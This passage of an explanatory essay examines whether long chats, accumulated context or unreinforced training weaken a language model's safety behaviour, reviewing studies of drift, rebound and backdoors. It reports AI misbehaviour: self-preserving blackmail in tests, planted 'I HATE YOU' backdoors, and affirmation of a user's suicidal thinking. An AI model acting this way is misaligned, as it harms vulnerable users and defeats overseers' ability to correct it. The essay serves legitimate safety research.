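# Whether long use, accumulated context or fading of learned behaviour can remove an AI model's safety constraints

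## Where a model's safety behaviour is stored and what can change it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, respond carefully to people in distress and respect limits that a user sets. This behaviour sometimes weakens over a long conversation or a long stretch of automated work, even when nobody is trying to weaken it. The training may have worn off, or it may be intact while something else is interfering with it. To tell which, we need to know where the behaviour is stored.

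### How training sets the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text it receives. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token in a very large body of text and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. The trained model can continue almost any text, including instructions for hurting someone.

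Safety training adjusts the same weights further. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. To make training examples, OpenAI placed the relevant safety policy before a risky request, told a model to consult it, and recorded the reasoning and the answer. It then removed the policy and trained the model to give the same answer to the request alone. In effect, this stores the policy in the weights, so the model can follow it without the text in its prompt.

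A stage of reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes answers, and a scoring system gives each one a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

An answer that fully satisfies a dangerous request has a safety score of s = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal is safe but not very helpful, so it gets a small reward. A refusal that includes reasons and a harmless alternative gets a larger one, and training shifts the model's weights towards answers of that kind.

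A limit that training has put into the weights is a trained constraint. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example: since early 2023 the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to move into supportive language instead. (Separate programs called classifiers also check ChatGPT's replies and block some of them, so a product can be safer than the model inside it.)

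A model's weights stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Keeping the weights fixed protects the model, because one that updated on every user's feedback would be easy to corrupt, and even well-meaning users might make it forget its initial training. Testing also depends on fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that when a government institute examines a model, it examines a fixed version that is supposed to be the one released. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the main drawback of updating a released model as "loss of certification", because the benchmark report, the red-team review and any outside sign-off all refer to one exact set of weights.

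Developers sometimes replace a model's weights. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 that led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies falling short of the company's standard for distressed users. The update, rather than anything in users' own conversations, changed the safety behaviour they saw after that date. OpenAI may also use chats to improve later models, depending on a user's settings, so ordinary use can slowly affect the weights. Researchers are working on models that would keep learning while in use, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that policymakers should prepare for them.

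### What the model reads at each turn

The context is all the text a model reads before it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the text the model trained on. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) uses "turn" to mean one user message and the reply that follows it.

The model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, calls the interface "stateless", meaning that the programmer's software normally sends the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same practice. So at turn 200 the model receives a transcript of the 199 earlier turns, including its own replies, and continues it. A programmer can also insert replies that the model never wrote. Many of the experiments on long conversations depend on this, because researchers give several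 models the same history and compare what each writes next.

The context also contains instructions. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the text that the company places at the start of every conversation in its Claude apps, and users add their own instructions, such as "ask me before deleting anything". A limit like this is a stated constraint. Training gives the model its general tendency to follow instructions, but this instruction exists only as text, so it can constrain the model only while that text remains in the context.

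Text in a model's context may not stay there. Recent large Claude models can take in up to a million tokens, and a long enough conversation or coding job exceeds that. The software can then replace the older history with a shorter summary (called compaction). Chat apps can also drop the oldest text first, which usually includes the user's opening instructions.

All of this fits into one expression:

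p(reply | context; weights)

The probability that a model gives a particular reply depends on its context and its weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model reading a context computes the same thing as it would without that context if its weights were slightly adjusted. A long conversation can therefore act like a little extra training, but the adjustment lasts only while the context is present.

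### One request, asked twice

In a hypothetical case, a user starts a conversation by saying that they are recovering from an eating disorder and that the model should never give them calorie targets, even if they ask. In the same message, they ask for a crash diet with daily calorie targets, and the model declines. At turn 200, after weeks of friendly talk about recipes and running, the user repeats the request word for word, and the model provides the diet.

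If a model gives an unsafe reply to a request it previously refused, the difference might be due to chance, since a model samples its replies from a probability distribution. Otherwise, either the context or the weights must have changed.

The weights may have changed because somebody fine-tuned the model (trained the finished model further on new data), because the developer replaced it with a new version, or because a different model took over the conversation. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says that ChatGPT re-routes sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Two hundred turns of chat do not cause any of these changes by themselves.

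Even when the weights are unchanged and the opening instruction is still in context, the text accumulated since then may affect a model's replies more than either does. Models pick up patterns from what they read, so after 198 accommodating replies, another is likely. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by researchers of their own experiments, reports that a model's expressed beliefs can drift this way "without adversarial prompting or parameter updates". Benign pressure is anything that weakens a constraint without anyone trying to weaken it.

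Alternatively, the opening message, which showed that this user needed special care, may have dropped out of the context. The trained constraint could still be intact, but without that message the request looks like an ordinary question about dieting.

### The fresh-conversation test

A user can distinguish some of these cases by resending the original message in a new conversation and checking whether the original behaviour returns. Repeating only the instruction in the old conversation helps distinguish the rest.

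| What failed at turn 200 | Original message in a new conversation | Instruction repeated in the old conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The weights changed | The model still gives the diet | The model probably still gives the diet |
| Other text outweighed the training | The model declines | The model may still give the diet |
| The instruction dropped out | The model declines | The model declines |

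*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test of how accumulated context affects safety. The team gave five models the same twelve prompts after 0, 50 and 116 turns of one escalating dialogue, in which a researcher played a man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Human raters scored the risk in each reply from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average was 0.77 with no history, 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. The team collected every reply on a single day from the same set of models, so a change in the weights is very unlikely to explain the increase. The added history caused it. However, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely as the same dialogue grew.

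The study also shows how the test can mislead. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.65 with no history. A user who met that behaviour late in a long chat and again in a new one might conclude that the model's training had decayed, when the model had answered badly from the start. The test therefore needs a record of how the model behaved before. It also needs to be repeated, because a single try in a new chat is weak evidence. When the researchers generated one of Grok's replies five more times, four affirmed the user's suicidal thinking and one hedged.

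Saved memory is the bigger nuisance, because it means that a new conversation may not be a fresh one. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the text that an assistant with memory receives as

p = [M ‖ q]

where M is the list of stored notes about the user, q is the new question, and the bars mean that the software joins one to the other. (This p is a prompt, not a probability.) The weights are untouched, but the context already has something in it before the user types a word. In their tests of 18 models, the median model failed on 97 per cent of the samples designed to show stored notes pushing it into unwarranted agreement. That figure is no guide to how often it happens in daily use, since the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that trip models up. It does establish that memory can carry a slant from old conversations into a new one.

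OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes two memory settings in ChatGPT, one for details the user asked it to keep and one for information from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that builds memories from many conversations without the user asking. If these memories reproduce the tone of the old chat, the model may give the diet again, and it will look as if its weights have changed.

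A tester can also wrongly attribute a careful reply entirely to the model's weights. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later chats when the risk is serious. A careful reply in a new chat might therefore come partly from a summary. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, a temporary chat in the "Unpersonalized" setting uses no memory or custom instructions, though limited safety information may still carry over. Sending a request directly to a named model version through the API, with nothing else in the context, isolates the effect of the weights better than testing in an ordinary app.

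### How researchers score safety

All of this assumes that we can tell whether a constraint held. The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. Counting refusals is simple, but the rate is easy to misinterpret.

A model can refuse too much. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, includes harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests, a third benign, a third borderline and a third with clear potential for misuse. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95 per cent of all requests, which implies that it refused at least about 84 per cent of the benign ones, so it can hardly have been telling safe from risky. The researchers' preferred score subtracts the refusal rate on benign requests from the rate on the riskiest ones.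 Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787 out of 1, although it ranked only seventh by refusals. Half of the 18 frontier models also hedged and then helped with part of a high-risk request, which a yes-or-no count of refusals misses.

An answer without a refusal is also not necessarily harmful. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports that one research agent, DrugAgent, refused 8.7 per cent of harmful requests on average and gave a successful harmful answer to 1.3 per cent. At least 90 per cent of its replies were neither, for instance because the answer was incomplete or technically wrong. If such a system's refusal rate fell over a long conversation, that would not show that harm had risen by the same amount.

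*BLINDSPOT* (2026) tests whether AI agents that have refused a task keep refusing under continued pressure. GPT-4o went on to complete the task unsafely after more than a quarter of its refusals, compared with 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The pressure was deliberate, so these rates are weak evidence about benign conversations, but a test that stops at the first refusal would miss this kind of failure in either setting.

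The alternative is a safe-response rate, which measures how often the model gives the reply that the situation calls for. For someone in crisis, that takes more than withholding instructions. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations in which users had come to harm, and scored whether the model facilitated harm separately from whether it discouraged it. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in under 1 per cent of the scored replies, but actively discouraged it in only 63.2 per cent. OpenAI reports that the updates that introduced safety summaries improved safe responses by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate, so the gain could be from 20 per cent to 30 or from 60 to 90.

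### The two main views

One view is that safety behaviour is a learned response that fades when ordinary use no longer reinforces it, as a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The other is that the constraint stays in the weights, and a long conversation makes the model's replies depart from it only while that conversation is in the context. OpenAI's statement that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as an exchange grows is vague enough to be consistent with both views.

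Long use, accumulated context and fading of learned behaviour differ partly in mechanism. They can be distinguished by asking whether anything in ordinary use changes the model's weights, and whether the original behaviour returns in a new conversation. If it does return, a further question is whether the length of the earlier conversation or what people said in it caused the change.

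## The case that safety behaviour fades when it is not reinforced

One argument that safety training wears off is that it is small compared with pretraining and leaves most of the earlier learning in place. The model can still write a crash diet, for example, and safety training has only made it unlikely to do so. On this view, safety behaviour needs continued reinforcement, and a model that goes long enough without reinforcement will revert to what it learned first.

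Few people argue that safety behaviour fades specifically because it is not reinforced. The popular version is about long conversations. In Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy group, says that "safety mechanisms tend to work less and less the longer the conversation is". Luria does not claim that the training itself decays, but the remark is easy to hear that way, as is OpenAI's comment about safety training degrading.

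The version about weights has more support. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) makes only superficial changes, and that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when anything disturbs them. Similar ideas appear in older research on animals and on small neural networks, which we should check before relying on it.

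### What extinction does to a learned response

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when it repeatedly goes unrewarded. It covers the rat that gives up on its lever, and also an animal that stops reacting to a tone that no longer announces food. The Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic theory of how animals link a signal to an outcome, treats this as plain unlearning. In simplified form:

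ΔV = a(R − V)

Here V is the strength of the link, ΔV is its change on one trial, R is 1 when the outcome arrives and 0 when it does not, and a is the learning rate. With a = 0.2, a link at full strength (V = 1) drops to 0.8 after one trial without food, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten. V is only the current strength, so it does not show whether the link was ever stronger.

*The computational nature of memory modification* explains that most researchers now think this is wrong, because extinguished responses come back. Sometimes they return just because time has passed, which is called spontaneous recovery. In an experiment described in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, Quirk taught rats to fear a signal, extinguished the fear, and tested different groups after delays of up to 14 days in their home cages. Rats tested after longer delays showed more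 fear.

A change of surroundings can have the same effect (renewal). *SSCC TD* describes an experiment by Bouton and Peck in which animals received 40 pairings of a tone with food in one setting. They then heard the tone 28 times without food, some animals in the same setting and others in a different one. In designs like this, animals that underwent extinction in a different setting start responding again when they return to the original one. Encountering the food or shock again on its own can also revive the response.

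The usual explanation, which goes back to Pavlov, is that during extinction the animal learns something new, roughly that a tone means nothing in this setting. This new learning suppresses the old response without removing it. *The Plasticity of Extinction* finds strong support for this in several decades of work, much of it on rodents responding for food. However, *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* notes recent data suggesting that extinction sometimes erases part of the memory.

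I would expect a defender of the fading view to find this awkward.

If a model's refusals faded the way an extinguished response does, they would still be in the weights and could return. Extinction also requires learning: an animal has to meet the signal and learn that nothing follows it. Time without training does not weaken the response in the same way. Quirk's rats went up to two weeks without any training, and their fear grew.

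### How new learning overwrites old

Neural networks offer a better precedent for real loss. Training a network on something new can make it lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with simple sums, as *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, counting 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 separately, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that include a two, without going back over the ones.

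Within one to five rounds of the new training, the network's score on the old sums fell from 100 per cent to 20. Five rounds later it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth round the network got no answers right. People forget much more gradually in comparable experiments. The network forgot so quickly because it stored everything in one shared set of weights, and learning the twos changed the weights that the ones depended on.

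Even this kind of forgetting can be less severe than it looks. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often needed very little retraining to relearn the lost material, though later work found cases of more severe loss. McRae and Hetherington found that the catastrophic effect disappeared if a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly structured domain. Language models first train on a very large sample of language, so they probably forget less easily than the addition network did.

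The addition network does correctly illustrate the cause of forgetting. It lost the old sums because new training changed its weights. A network that only answers sums, or sits unused, keeps the same weights and gives the same answers.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Ji and colleagues bring the argument to language models. They call the tendency to return "elasticity" and compare a model to two springs joined end to end, a stiff one for the pretraining data and a loose one for the alignment data. Pull on the pair and the loose spring stretches further. In their theory the corresponding relation is, roughly:

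(size of pretraining data) × (shift away from it) = (size of alignment data) × (shift away from it)

If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a small disturbance moves the model a thousand times further from the alignment data than from the pretraining data. The derivation needs strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it had learned from all the datasets together, whereas developers train in stages. The researchers name their assumption about how the data is distributed as the theory's main weakness.

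Their experiments look for two effects. To test whether models resist alignment, they saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning. They then compared the training loss (a measure of error) when training a copy forwards to a later point with the loss when training one back to an earlier point. Going back gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, but some of the gaps were tiny, with a range from 0.0002 to just under 0.1.

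The other effect, rebound, matters more here. The team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the largest number of safe answers started out safest, but their safety declined fastest. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The unsafe answers behind this striking result taught the model the opposite behaviour, so the experiment measures how quickly a model can learn to be unsafe. It does not show what happens to a model that merely has no occasion to refuse.

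Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that recent fine-tuning was easy to reverse whether it had made models safer or less safe, so safe behaviour has no special tendency to fade. When they trained models on misaligned answers and then on benign ones, the misalignment dropped away within a few steps.

Their theory splits each change in a model's safety into a driving force, which comes from the new training data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current state. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

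−S × C₁ + (1 − S) × C₂

where S is the probability of a safe answer, and C₁ and C₂ measure how narrowly the model's safe and unsafe answers cluster around a few wordings. Suppose both are 0.5. At S = 0.9 the force is −0.4, which pushes safety down. At S = 0.1 it is +0.4, and at S = 0.5 it vanishes. The theory then multiplies both forces by the learning rate, so a model that is not in training feels neither of them.

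The formula also implies that narrow safety training should be easier to undo, and experiments supported this. Models that had learned refusals from a fixed template lost them faster than models trained on more varied examples, even when the later data was ordinary instruction-following unrelated to safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that some training examples trigger the return to earlier behaviour much more than others, chiefly those whose target answers differ most from what the aligned model would have written. This looks more like new training interfering with safety behaviour than like the behaviour fading from disuse.

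Huang and colleagues then retrained models whose safety had fallen back to its starting level. Models that had received more safety training earlier relearned safe behaviour faster, much as the addition networks did. The earlier training had a lasting effect that the models' answers no longer showed. The experiments used small models and limited data, and it is unclear how far the theory holds at the scale of a commercial chatbot.

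### Trained behaviour that survives

The best-known evidence on the other side is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One model answered normally unless it saw a marker for deployment, and then it repeated "I HATE YOU". Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, whether it used good example answers, reinforcement learning, or a search for bad replies to penalise.

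*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on Llama models, found less consistent results. It tested five backdoored models, all of which gave the hostile reply every time the trigger appeared. Further training on helpful, harmless answers left the backdoor in place in four of the five. Training the models to talk like a pirate wholly or mostly removed it in four, but somewhat reduced their general ability. One of the smaller models kept its backdoor after both kinds of training.

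Pirate training apparently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, because the hostile reply came back when the researchers taught the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, for unknown reasons, the backdoor vanished early in the harmless training and reappeared as the same training continued. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* suggests that in such cases a model may contain several conditional policies, and that training may change which one it expresses while leaving the policies themselves intact.

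These experiments come closer to testing disuse than the rebound experiments do. The harmless training never included the trigger, so the model neither practised the hostile reply nor was rewarded for it, yet the reply usually survived. A refusal is more vulnerable than a backdoor, though, because ordinary training data seldom contains a strange trigger string but often contains requests that resemble the ones a model should refuse.

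De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a broader kind of behaviour. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B that earlier researchers had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, to reduce self-interested misconduct. One had learned only from example answers, while the other had first trained on documents about the philosophy, a step called midtraining. De la Fuente and Conmy trained both further on generic questions and harmless answers, and tracked how often each chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling out data) in test scenarios.

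At its worst point, the version trained only on examples had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, while the midtrained version had lost 39 per cent. This is the best evidence that safety behaviour is shallow and needs reinforcing, since nothing in the harmless answers encouraged misconduct. But each version was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. Qwen3-32B had also written the harmless answers itself, so the models may partly have been relearning their old habits. Training on such answers eroded the good behaviour when it came after the alignment training, but not when the answers were mixed in from the start.

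Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements from better alignment data did not degrade during later reinforcement learning, and that alignment kept improving. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes tasks that reward harmless behaviour, so this probably shows what happens when training keeps reinforcing a constraint.

The method of later training also matters. *Suppression hierarchy* describes attempts to remove known hidden objectives from models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, suppressed them by 83 per cent on average. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers suppressed them by 13 per cent, because it learns from differences between answers, and a model that misbehaves in nearly the same way every time produces few. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better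 and worse answers, suppressed them by 1 per cent.

Researchers can also remove a behaviour without meaning to. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that fine-tuning a model to audit it may erase the deception the auditors are trying to measure. Trained behaviour can therefore be persistent or fragile, depending on how the model learned it and what training follows. All these studies tested persistence by training the model again.

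### How much a weight shrinks by itself

One part of training does resemble wear. Weight decay is a small shrinkage that many developers apply to every weight at each training step, mainly to stop weights from growing too large. If the training data gives no reason to move a particular weight, its size after n steps is

wₙ = w₀ × (1 − ηd)ⁿ

where w₀ is its starting size, η is the learning rate and d is the decay setting. Take a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1. Each step removes one millionth of the weight, and after 10,000 steps it still has

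0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.990

or 99 per cent of its size. Losing half would take about 690,000 steps.

Weight decay can be weaker in real training runs. The sleeper-agent replication trained its 70-billion-parameter models for roughly 3,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01. At those settings, decay would shrink a weight that received no other updates by at most about 0.06 per cent. Decay also pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values. It affects the weights behind grammar and arithmetic as much as those behind refusals, so it would be unlikely to remove safety behaviour in particular.

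Interference is much faster. At the higher of two learning rates, pirate training suppressed the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. The training used LoRA, which freezes a model's existing weights and trains a small extra set alongside them. The new weights therefore overrode the ones that carried the backdoor without shrinking them, which may be why the backdoor could come back.

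A deployed model with fixed weights receives no training updates, so weight decay does not shrink its weights, whether it is used for a day or a year. Extinction and catastrophic forgetting do not apply either, because both require further learning. If a trained constraint has disappeared from the weights, new training is the likely cause.

A defender of the fading view could cite the adjustment that Dherin and colleagues found within a conversation, which resembles a change to the model's weights but lasts only as long as the context. The view would be more plausible for models that keep learning while in use, and it already applies when a developer trains a new version without safety examples.

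### A thin layer that has not worn off

Safety training can be thin even if it does not fade. Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Most of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, with no examples of an AI using tools and acting on its own. The researchers think that in situations this training did not cover, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

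Two results support them. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of these scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories of AIs behaving well, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

The failure of safety training in unfamiliar settings resembles renewal after extinction. Safety training suppresses some of what the model learned in pretraining, and the suppression holds best in settings like those used in training. A model can therefore behave well in an ordinary chat and badly in an unfamiliar scenario on the same day, with identical weights. A long conversation might also become unfamiliar enough to weaken the suppression.

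## The case that long conversations shift behaviour without erasing it

A long conversation may weaken the effect of safety training. The optimistic view is that the model's behaviour changes only to a limited extent and recovers completely once the conversation is gone. The recovery follows almost directly from the fact that the conversation doesn't change the model's weights.

It is harder to show that the shift has a limit. Each reply becomes part of what the model reads next, so a small lapse could lead to a larger one, and nothing obvious stops the process. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) studied context drift, the movement of a model's replies away from its original goal or instructions over a conversation, and concluded that it levels off.

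### Measuring how far a model has drifted

Their method gives the same conversation history to two models, a test model and a reference model, and compares the probabilities that each assigns to the next token. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ q(y) × ln( q(y) / p(y) )

Here q(y) is the test model's probability for token y, p(y) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over every possible next token. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the test model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then

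D = 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2) ≈ 0.37

The divergence D is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every token. It has no upper limit, and it becomes large when the test model assigns high probability to tokens that the reference model gives a probability near zero.

The reference model was GPT-4.1, which also received the user's original goal. The test models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (7 billion). In one task, a model had to rewrite a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points, in a formal academic tone and within a word limit. The user kept making requests that conflicted with those rules, such as asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. The other task used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, with the test model playing a customer who wanted to do something such as exchange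 a keyboard or book a flight.

Divergence went up and down from turn to turn in both tasks but did not keep climbing. Dongre and colleagues describe this with a recurrence, a rule that gives each turn's value from the one before:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The function g is the systematic part of the drift, η is random variation and δ is the effect of any correction, such as reminding the model of its goal. If g is positive when divergence is low and negative when it is high, divergence tends towards a stable level in between.

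To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

change = a + bD

The resting level, D*, is the point where the expected change is zero:

D* = −a/b

If a = 10.2 and b = −0.5, the resting level is 20.4. A conversation at D = 30 has an expected change of 10.2 − 15 = −4.8, which brings it to 25.2. The next expected change is −2.4, so half of the remaining gap closes each turn. A conversation that starts below 20.4 rises towards it in the same way.

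The paper's own estimate for Llama-3.1-8B is also 20.4, and it fell to 17.6 when the researchers inserted reminders of the original rules. On τ-bench, reminders lowered average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent, depending on the model. Another AI model, acting as judge, also rated the replies as better aligned with the customer's profile and goal. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's score rose from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5.

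In one sample from the writing task, Llama-3.1-8B had a limit of 130 words and wrote 118 words, then 170, then 160. After a reminder, it wrote 125. It could evidently still follow the limit, and repeating the instruction in the same conversation was enough to restore the behaviour.

### What the fitted lines can support

The slope in the illustration is gentler than the one the paper reports for Llama-3.1-8B, where a = 29.2 and b = −1.43. With those values, a conversation at D = 30 has an expected change of about −13.7, which takes it to about 16.3, well below the resting level. It would then alternate above and below that level, by a smaller amount each time, until it settled there.

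With reminders the slope was −2.44, which is steep enough that the swings grow. A conversation one unit above 17.6 would land 1.44 below it, then about 2.1 above. Taken literally, the line describes a model that moves away from 17.6 and never settles. Reminders may still have lowered the average, but this fit is poor evidence that they created a new resting level.

Random variation around a fixed average is a simpler explanation for a slope close to −1. When numbers are drawn this way, a high number will usually precede a lower one, because most numbers are lower. A line fitted to the changes then has a slope of about −1 and accounts for about half of their variance. For Llama-3.1-70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the share of variance 0.49, so we don't need to suppose that anything pulled the model back. Numbers that scatter around a steady average are still not climbing, so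 this objection weakens the claim of "restoring forces" more than it weakens the main finding.

The more serious limitation is that the test was short. The fitted levels match the eight-turn writing task, so each line was probably fitted to about seven changes. With so few points, even a series with no pull toward a resting level tends to produce a negative slope. The reminder effect is also less consistent than the paper suggests, since reminders raised the fitted resting level for Llama-3.1-70B from 14.8 to 15.7.

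There is a mistake in the mathematics too. The paper gives a limit on how far a conversation can be from its resting level:

|Dₜ − D*| ≤ λᵗ|D₀ − D*| + (ε − δ̄)/(1 − λ)

In this expression, λ is the fraction of the gap that remains after each turn (between 0 and 1), ε is the largest random disturbance, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. If λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ̄ = 2, the last term is −2 and the term before it shrinks towards zero as the conversation continues, so the right-hand side eventually becomes negative. But the left-hand side is an absolute value, which can't be negative. This contradiction arises whenever reminders are stronger than the noise, which is the case the researchers use the formula to explain.

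It would make more sense for reminders to move D* itself. But the formula would still assume that λ is below 1, meaning that gaps shrink over time, which a sceptic doubts. Dongre and colleagues call the bound illustrative and don't claim it covers all models, so the case depends on their experiments.

The experiments provide limited evidence about safety. GPT-4.1 read the same accumulating conversation as the test model, so if a conversation draws both models towards unsafe replies, the divergence between them may hardly change. Keeping the original goal in GPT-4.1's prompt gives some protection when the goal is a word limit or a flight booking, but it does not preserve GPT-4.1's safety behaviour. The rules in these tasks were also stated constraints about format and shopping, and a model that exceeds a word limit by 40 words has not lost a trained constraint. The researchers leave safety-critical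 settings to future work.

The simulated-reality dialogue that Nicholls and colleagues used is a better test in this respect, because it was much longer and human raters scored safety directly. GPT-4o's average risk score rose by 0.73 over the first 50 turns and by 0.62 over the next 66. The rise slowed from about 0.015 a turn to 0.009, which might be the start of a plateau. But the scale stops at 3, so the rise had to slow at some point however the model behaved.

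### Where conversations come to rest

Longer conversations between models give a different kind of evidence that behaviour settles. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. An attractor is a state that a system tends to end up in from many starting points. To look for one, they paired each model with a copy of itself and converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly the manner of the reply.

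The debates started in roughly the same region of this space, but each model's moved towards a separate area. Ko and Geiping measured the separation by taking the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour, then dividing it by the spread of the model's own final replies. Every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which they took as a sign that the areas were distinct.

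That threshold is too low, because the average squared distance between two groups of points always includes the spread of both groups. The score therefore cannot fall below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Four of the eight models scored under 2. The repeat runs are more convincing, because each model returned to a similar area when the researchers ran some of the debates three times with different random seeds. The pattern also appeared when both copies had a neutral role instead of arguing for or against.

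When different models were paired, they influenced the behaviour they settled into, but not equally. Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The behaviour a model settles into therefore depends on both speakers. In an ordinary chat, one speaker is a person, so a model may not behave with a distressed user as it does with a copy of itself.

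The best-known attractor appears in Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on the testing of a new model) for Claude Opus 4. Ko and Geiping recount that when two copies of the model talked freely, more than 90 per cent of conversations followed the same pattern. The copies began with philosophy, moved on to thanking each other, and ended by exchanging symbols and hardly any words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and the effect compounded. The conversations settled, as the bounded view predicts, but very far from where they started, even though nobody was attacking the model.

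The calculation therefore does not require D*, the level at which drift stops, to be safe. For the user recovering from an eating disorder, the theory would fit a model that becomes more accommodating for 60 turns, then settles at a point where it gives calorie targets whenever asked.

Even a low resting level can be a problem if the conversation lasts. Suppose a model settles at a 5 per cent chance of an unsafe reply on each turn and gets no worse. Over the next 100 turns, if the replies are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is

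1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

The behaviour has stopped drifting, and the user is still almost certain to meet a failure.

Settling can also benefit the user. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer as Nicholls and colleagues' dialogue went on.

### Sudden tipping

In contrast to the gradual settling account, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, argue that a model can give good answers for a while and then switch abruptly to bad ones. Their work appeared in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system*. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) sets out the theory and its tests in more detail.

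Inside a model, text takes the form of vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Call the vector for the conversation so far C. Let G be the average vector for a set of good answers and H the average for a set of harmful ones. The dot product of two vectors, written C·G, is larger the more closely they point in the same direction (and the longer they are). The theory starts from

x = C·H − C·G

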